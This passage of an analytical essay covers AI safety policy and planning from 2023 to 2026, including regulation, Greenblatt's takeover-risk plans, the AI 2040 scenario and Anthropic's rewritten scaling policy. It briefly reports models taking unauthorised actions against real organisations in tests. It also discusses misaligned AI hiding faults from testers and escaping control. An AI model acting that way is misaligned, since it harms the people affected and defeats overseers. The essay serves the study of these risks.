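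OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former lab employees asked Newsom to sign. Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had recently left OpenAI, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed an actual bill. They said they were not surprised, and the veto fight confirmed a distrust that these two, at least, already had.

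### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The week he won the election, the newsletter Transformer had called the repeal likely, so it should not have changed many minds. It was much less clear what would replace the order, because some of Trump's advisers strongly opposed regulation while others, notably Musk, were very worried about AI risks. Three days after the repeal, a new order made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance".

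In February the successor to the Bletchley summit met in Paris under a new name, the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, so its refusal is weak evidence that it cared less about safety. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

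Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected CAISI to move from safety to acceleration, but it kept testing models.

The White House set out its AI programme in July in *Winning the Race* (2025), also known as the AI Action Plan. In its opening words, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan also included safety measures. It told CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, and recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems. But it placed no duties on the labs, and it advised federal agencies to steer AI funding away from states with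 burdensome rules.

Republicans in Congress had meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. When two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, reached a compromise on it, a journalist covering AI policy wrote that AI safety advocates kept "losing every single major policy fight". In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the same journalist admitted that less than a day later Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal and the moratorium had failed. The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

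The White House tried again in December. Trump signed an order setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The White House (2026) then proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which had not become law by July.

### Laws that passed anyway

The European Union went in the other direction. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and in many cases calls for outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta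 refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It omits SB 1047's yearly audit and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, so a lab that publishes a weak framework and follows it complies with the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

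New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it close to California's law before she signed it in December. Transformer reported the changes under the heading "Hochul guts the RAISE Act".

Even weak state laws can make it harder for labs to break their promises. Before SB 53, a lab that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. But according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, the Software & Information Industry Association cited the law as a reason for Congress to pass a single national framework.

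### What a promise is worth without a law behind it

A lab that keeps a demanding promise while its rivals ignore theirs falls behind. If the lab expects a law soon, the disadvantage is temporary, and it has a reason to show that the rules are workable. Without a law coming, the disadvantage lasts indefinitely, so the same promise became less believable in 2025, even if nobody at the lab had become less sincere.

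Some researchers concluded that the companies had never been sincere. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, "Companies spent 2023 insisting they were extremely concerned about safety". It added that the industry's "fickle policy promises" had since "revealed their true colors", and that resistance to holding AI companies accountable was greater than ever.

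Altman's testimony is good evidence for part of this charge. In May 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI had also asked the White House that March for relief from state AI laws. Still, it is hard to tell insincerity apart from a response to a change in government, because a lab that sincerely wanted rules for everyone might stop asking for them when it saw no chance of getting them.

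AI Now had also long criticized the industry, so its verdict is little evidence of whether people who had trusted the labs changed their minds. Karnofsky is better evidence, because he had helped design the voluntary commitments and he too came to see political will as weak.

These events are relevant to how many careful developers to expect and whether anyone outside the labs would make a careless one slow down, but they did not make alignment look harder or easier.

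### Washington returns to testing

The American government began to show more interest in safety in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Axios described this as a sharp change from the earlier approach of innovating quickly without guardrails.

At the start of June, Trump signed an order that invites developers to submit their most capable models for government review up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says American policy has come full circle in 17 months. But Biden's order required developers to report the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's lets them choose whether to submit the model itself.

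Officials worked out the details over the summer and presented them to leading companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the review covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of her sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials, appear to be exempt.

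One reported rule would limit employees' access to their own lab's model during the review. If the report is right, the review could briefly restrict how a lab uses its best model internally, which Biden's order never did. Outsiders can't check whether the report is right. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime".

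Congress had public proposals to consider but made little progress. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the draft *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The same week as the draft, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules based on recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). These were the state laws that the White House wanted to override. Bipartisan talks in the Senate also stalled, and in late September Cruz hoped to resume them after the November elections.

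### Trump, China and the White House accord

By September the hacking incidents had made AI safety a national issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of Chinese President Xi Jinping.

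His government was less dismissive in private. It had just held its first AI dialogue with China, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel may help each side learn about the other's accidents, but it doesn't limit what either builds.

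Trump ruled out going further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters on the day of the announcement, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said working with Xi to govern AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Trump treats the American lead as a reason not to slow down, which is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead for slowing down.

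Later that day, 29 September, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
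2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

An outside audit is more than SB 53 requires, and SB 1047 would have made one compulsory, but the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

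Like the companies in 2023, the signatories left room for the measures to become law later, agreeing only that this may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The companies' patchy record on their 2023 promises is a reason to be cautious about the accord.

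### How much of the turn remains

| Measure | What it asks of developers | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Report on the training, security and testing of very large models | Breach of a legal duty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
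| Federal review, June 2026 | Submit the most capable models up to 30 days before release | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | No penalty |

The American government has gone further on testing than it had in 2024. It has testing agreements with five leading developers instead of two, and it asks to examine models that Biden's order only required companies to describe. The testing institutes have also kept operating under their new names. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the British institute caught two leading models taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, although it had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards.

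Governments have reversed almost none of the legal changes made in 2025. No federal duty has replaced the one Trump revoked, and the binding rules come from Europe and the states. California's rules may not be much of a deterrent, because the top fine is trivial for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The midterm elections of 3 November could change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which upset Republican plans to override state AI laws (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). Bracy (2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*) thinks the results suggest a swing from a brief era of deregulation back towards oversight. Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although AI decided few votes outside some local races and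 ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. These might slow AI development more than any safety rule so far, but much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity and local costs.

Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto federal legislation. Hashim's early count gave the Democrats up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join them.

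It is unclear how firmly Trump would resist regulation. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as then saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". But the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) that he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he objects only to international rules, he might sign an American law.

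Under either version, Washington will not help much with a treaty. At the same meeting Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Four days later UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI, which he hopes to pursue through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But he indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries had agreed on principles, although his party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

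## Planning for developers who are rushed and have little support

The plan to build a lead and use it for safety work depended on a lab that was both ahead and careful. By early 2025 some researchers had stopped counting on there being such a lab. They began designing their work for companies that would be rushed, not very worried about misalignment, and under little government pressure to do better.

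Buck Shlegeris argued for this kind of planning in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). He worried that a lot of safety planning dealt with "overly optimistic scenarios" in which a responsible developer had a substantial lead. He wanted more work on the pessimistic cases, though he didn't want everyone to switch to them.

### Four levels of caution

Shlegeris described four situations in which safety researchers might find themselves. In the most cautious one, a developer has to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its system is safe enough to run. Shlegeris usually took this to mean that the developer's AI systems have less than a 1% chance of escaping in their first year of use, and less than a 5% chance if a model is trying fairly hard to get around the safety measures. The overall risk would be minimal if every developer met this standard, but he thought competition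 would probably stop them from meeting it.

A "rushed reasonable developer" takes the danger seriously but is too hurried to implement protections carefully or err on the side of caution. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety work and unwilling to put much effort into it. The last regime is existential war, in which the developer is fighting an enemy and doesn't care whether it loses to that enemy or to its own AI. This is full enmity in the 2013 race model, and Shlegeris thinks such a war would justify much more aggressive choices.

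The technical problem could be equally hard in all four regimes. They differ in how much care and time developers give it, which is what institutional pessimists worry about.

### Ten people and a small budget

Shlegeris describes one version of the rushed unreasonable developer in detail. In his scenario, ten people at an AI company are very worried about a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The company talks about AI risk now and then but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Like many start-ups, it lets staff start projects without much permission, so the ten can introduce safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate these employees than to fire them.

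This rules out many measures. The ten have little computing power (Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3% of the company's total), so their measures have to use little of it. Colleagues would also soon undo any measure that made their own work harder. A measure can still be complicated if only the ten have to deal with it. Shlegeris therefore became more interested in techniques that one team can run by itself.

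The ten people could choose from the same kinds of work as safety staff at a responsible company. They could collect concrete evidence of danger, which might persuade others to take more care. They could make it harder for the company's AI to escape or do serious damage. Or they could do alignment research, aiming for a model they would be as comfortable as possible trusting with important decisions.

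Far more people with the same worries would be working outside the company, and Shlegeris wanted them to help. If one irresponsible company is clearly ahead, careful companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt, even if their own systems end up less safe as a result. If several companies are about equally advanced and only some are careless, the careful ones can do the research that benefits everyone, and the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company.

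Shlegeris made an exception for Anthropic, where he thought many people would try to apply reasonable safety techniques. But if many companies were using powerful AI at the same time, he thought it very likely that at least some would be as careless as the one he described. The scenario also depends on the ten staying at the company. He usually advised people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, but many of OpenAI's safety staff had just left.

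### Whether ten people could do much

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Shlegeris was too hopeful. He thought nearly all of the useful measures would disrupt other people's work, because companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. Another commenter agreed, adding that a rushed company treats a system that only just works as finished, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

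As an exception, Shah later allowed that the ten could review AI systems' past actions inside the company, particularly if the review also produced information the company wanted. Someone else suggested choosing safety measures that also improve the product. That would address part of Shah's objection, but a company will pay most readily to prevent failures that its customers notice, and the failures Shlegeris fears might not be visible until it is too late.

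The commenters also disagreed about how much computing power the ten people would get. Ten people out of about 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff, so 1% of the computing power is a natural starting point. One commenter had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to 3%, arguing that the company would see other benefits in some of what the ten wanted to do. Shah guessed 0.3%, because the ten would need less computing power than the people building new models and the company would value their work less. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got only 1% to 2%, despite a public promise of far more. A careless company that had promised nothing would probably give less, so 3% looks too high. Shah didn't think the difference mattered much, because he believed people could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

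He was more worried about who the ten would be, because he thought a very well-chosen group might achieve something but ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. In reply, a commenter accepted that at least some of the ten would need a degree of drive and political skill unusual among AI safety people.

Even a capable group could be shut out. The company might keep its teams apart, or decide that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Once AI could do most of the research, a small trusted circle might run the most advanced project in secret. Shah pointed out that teams can become isolated without anyone intending harm, because information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless it works hard to prevent this. OpenAI's handling of the early warnings before the Hugging Face breach may be an example.

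### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had helped Shlegeris develop these ideas. In October 2025 he set out five plans for different amounts of political will. Plans that assume less political will leave less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
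| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A little computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Plan A leaves time for extensive safety research while AI improves slowly and under control. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on misalignment, then quickly hands over to AI systems, perhaps using makeshift methods. Those systems would then do most of the work of making their successors safe. In Plan D, which is close to Shlegeris's scenario, the small team tries to get useful research out of the company's AI and to prepare a plausibly safe handover. Under Plan E, there is too little dedicated effort for a technical strategy, so the priority is to increase political will.

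Plan C is roughly what many people had hoped for in 2023. Greenblatt placed it in the middle of his scale, with two worse situations below it.

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), a forum essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, gives Greenblatt's figure for Plan D as about 45% and describes Plan D as roughly today's world. By these estimates, moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by about 30 percentage points. The small team may not account for all of that reduction, since a company that tolerates such a team may also be more careful in other ways.

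Despite the low risk under Plan A, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D. Company staff and leaders have the most influence over those two plans, whereas Plans A and B depend on governments.

### How much of the risk political will could remove

On Greenblatt's 2025 figures, going from Plan D to Plan A would remove 38 of the 45 percentage points of risk, or 84%. By July 2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%, so the same move would remove 26 points, or 58%. The CeSIA essay explains that the larger reduction requires a near-ideal Plan A, and countries could cooperate less well than that, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that alignment had come to look harder to him.

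An overall risk estimate also requires the probability of each plan. Greenblatt and four coauthors of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimated these probabilities in 2026, and one of the four, Eli Lifland, also estimated the risks. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reports both sets of figures. The plans' definitions had changed slightly by then. In the new Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to widen its lead. In Plan C+, American regulation backs a slowdown, while in Plan C the leading company slows down without that regulation. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed but spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. In Plan E, they spend less than 1%.

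| Plan | Risk of takeover (Lifland) | Chance of the plan happening (five authors) | Midpoint of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 3–15% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 8–15% | 11.5% |
| C+ | 55% | 8–25% | 16.5% |
| C | 60% | 10–20% | 15% |
| D | 75% | 25–50% | 37.5% |

The midpoints add up to 89.5%. The rest covers other outcomes, including an indefinite halt to AI development, for which Lifland's table gives no risk. Leaving those out, the weighted average is

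$$\frac{9(28)+11.5(50)+16.5(55)+15(60)+37.5(75)}{89.5} \approx 61\%$$

If Plan A were certain to happen, the risk would still be 28%. The other 33 percentage points, slightly more than half of the total, come from the chance that something worse happens instead. The total stays between 56% and 67% for any odds within the authors' ranges.

The risk estimates are much less certain. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, which assume that each plan starts in early 2029. He was confident only that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The 28% also includes non-technical risks, because a signed agreement can still go wrong through cheating or bad regulation.

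Political will also seems to reduce risk in ways other than providing more time. In Lifland's estimates, the dangerous period, from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over, lasts about 1.1 years under Plan C and one year under Plan D. Plan C adds only about five weeks, yet the estimated risk is 15 points lower. A company willing to slow down at all would presumably also spend more on safety and take warnings more seriously.

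The estimates in *AI 2040* differ far more on the risks than on the odds of each plan. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 90%, twice Greenblatt's figure. For the paper's story of how Plan C might go, Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the risk at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Greenblatt's figure for Plan C is almost the same as his figure for Plan A, though the two may not cover the same conditions. By Greenblatt's estimates, persuading the leading company to slow down for a few months would achieve most of what a treaty could, which fits his advice to concentrate on Plans C and D.

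In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains why he expects less from a lead of a few months. A misaligned system that understands its situation might hide the problem until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on testing to find every fault. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. Safe training may also take longer. If he is right, a few months won't help much, and researchers have more reason to work towards something like Plan A.

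Greenblatt has the better-documented forecasting record of the two in one respect, since he ranked second among 413 entries for forecasting AI in 2025, as Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But skill at predicting AI progress over a year is only weak evidence about the chance of a takeover, and nobody has been able to check estimates of that chance against events.

### A plan that assumes cooperation

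Shlegeris had asked what a few people could do at a company that barely tolerated them. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project took a very different approach with *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story about what governments should do if they took the danger seriously.

In the story, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what chips they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

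Research starts again in 2030 under four principles. Developers go slowly enough to be highly confident of safety, and they publish nearly all of their research. Companies in many countries are allowed to catch up. Fourth, the countries must be able to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal fails, so China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize or destroy the other's new computers without attacking the other's territory.

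In the Plan A scenario, AI matches the best human experts in every field in 2035, and the countries involved then stop making it more capable. During the pause, they turn alignment into a mature science, with AI systems doing much of the research. They resume development towards superintelligence in 2040. According to Hamamoto, Lifland estimates that Plan A would provide a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D.

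The project didn't write this because it had become optimistic about governments. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo". All five authors who gave odds rated Plan D the most likely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, slightly higher than the range in Lifland's comparison. Even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Nine months earlier, Greenblatt, one of the authors, had advised concentrating on Plans C and D.

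They had other reasons to write about an unlikely success. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when somebody thinks through the details, so he wanted to test his own that way. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people can use it as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals. He also thinks political change happens mainly in crises, when a government is likely to use whatever plausible plan is ready.

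The test was lenient on the United States. As Alexander explains, the scenario stipulates that America makes good choices, while other countries act in their own interests and may try to cheat. A reader commenting on the announcement thought the politics needed more attention. The plan assumes that a president will see AI and rivalry with China as one problem, whereas most politicians treat them separately. The same reader asked why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies.

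Some people who are more pessimistic about alignment thought Plan A didn't go far enough. In a forum discussion with the AI Futures Project, one of them agreed that it makes sense to prepare for the unlikely case that political will suddenly appears. But Plan A requires researchers to publish new methods, and this critic wanted to stop them from sharing those methods. An author replied that stopping publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He added that an indefinite halt, which the project calls Plan S, was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. The project prefers Plan A mainly because it expects any deal to halt AI to break down eventually, with less alignment research done by then.

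### Whether planning for low standards makes them normal

Planning for careless companies could make carelessness more acceptable. If researchers design safety measures for a company that devotes 3% of its computing power to safety, executives may come to see 3% as reasonable. Politicians may conclude that companies can make AI safe without slowing down.

The CeSIA essay makes a related criticism of Greenblatt's plans, that they treat political will as fixed when people could be trying to change it. It says American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and calls for at least as many advocates as researchers. Its author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

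The criticism is only partly fair. Shlegeris's list of what the ten could produce starts with evidence that might increase political will, and the whole purpose of Plan E is to increase political will. But both writers do put most of their technical effort into getting by with little support.

Researchers have good reason to plan for rushed developers with little support, because a safety technique protects nobody if companies find it too expensive to use. One commenter on Shlegeris's post wrote that the only techniques that count are those that companies deploy in time. Ten people with a small budget can't use a technique that requires a ten-year pause, but a careful lab could still use a technique designed for them.

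Figures in the CeSIA essay support both this reply and the essay's own case. In a rating of safety practices by the nonprofit SaferAI, the best company scored 35%, while a company that adopted every best practice already in use at any lab would score 59%. The essay concludes that political will is lacking, not ideas. But companies that leave so many existing practices unused are also unlikely to adopt more expensive ones voluntarily.

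Safety techniques that are easy to adopt may even make strict rules easier to pass. The essay calls for engineering that makes safety measures easy to agree to, such as a shared library of ready-made techniques, and a government will meet less resistance if its requirements are easy to meet. On the other hand, a company that has adopted the easy measures can point to them when it argues against rules that would slow it down. Both effects are plausible, but the arguments so far rest on reasoning about incentives, not on examples of either effect.

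The estimates in *AI 2040* allow a rough comparison of how much technical work and advocacy could reduce risk. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening. If better techniques cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 35%, the overall risk would fall by 2.8 percentage points. If advocates instead moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, it would fall by 2.6. Lifland gives Plan D a 25% chance, and on his risk figures the same two changes would reduce overall risk by 2.5 and 4.7 points. Advocacy therefore looks about as valuable as technical work on Greenblatt's numbers and nearly twice as valuable on Lifland's. But ten points would be a very large gain for Plan A, which the authors give only a 3% to 15% chance, and nobody knows how much advocacy it would take.

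Researchers can reduce the danger of lowering standards by stating clearly how much risk remains after using techniques that need few resources. Greenblatt estimates a 45% risk of takeover under Plan D even with the small team at work.

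## Rewritten safety frameworks, 2023–2026

Safety staff at a rushed company can cite its published safety framework when they ask for more care, but the company can rewrite the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rewrote theirs between 2023 and 2026, adding some protections and making others depend on what their rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped what many had taken for a promise to pause, which started a long public argument about whether it had ever made such a promise.

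### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), of September 2023, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

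Anthropic's framework had a narrow exception from the start. The company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. It let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

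Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included an exception that depended on rivals, but only in a footnote. On the first page, which did not mention the exception, the company still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that would keep the risks acceptable.

In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far from each threshold. It removed a rule that tests should leave a sixfold margin before a model became dangerous, because nobody could estimate such margins reliably. It added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research.

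Anthropic raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its last assessment under the old rule was three days late, and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Three days is trivial, and few companies would have disclosed it. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. That is believable, given what testers elsewhere said about short deadlines, but the company did respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

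Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to work out the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards, than through theft of the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that Anthropic may also have been fitting the standard to the security it had.

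### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

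| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Pause, unless a less careful rival is about to pass the same threshold | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has made the risks acceptable | No threshold at this level |
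| Safety goals | Broad standards, mostly undefined at higher levels | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months |
| Outside review of reports | Some expert advice | Required for the most capable models if the public report omits important information |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, so the rewrite weakened only its promises about future models. Some of the additions are improvements. The risk reports also cover models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released, if they pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. Anthropic also has to explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, which Williams and Freund knew of no other leading lab doing in a structured way.

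The rewrite removed the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only the higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress. This got less attention than the change to the promise to pause. Only two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the old rules required only for models that crossed the threshold.

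The case for relaxing the security rules also has a gap. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, is "currently not possible" without government help. But Anthropic moved SL4, one level lower, to its industry recommendations. A company working at full speed may be unable to reach SL4 either, but RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't establish that.

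Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also removed cyber operations, which it had been monitoring without a formal threshold. It gave no reason for either change. Five months later, it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Those break-ins were far less severe than the catastrophes the policy addresses, but they make the removal of cyber operations harder to defend.

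### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by the summer. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Most of the revisions were small. One allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, to request an outside review of any risk report. Another reduced the number of people who must see the full report, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200. Anthropic must now also disclose each redaction in the public version.

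Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already had an appendix on competitors, which describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay its work. One of them makes company policy of an old plan to build a lead and use it to work on safety. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

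In the second situation, all the competitors at that level are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that each of them can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay its own work until it has matched their protections. In the third, a single competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

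These promises don't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the case that most worries institutional pessimists. The leading American labs were nearly level in early 2026, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that it was alone in front. A single careless lab near the front would release Anthropic from the second promise.

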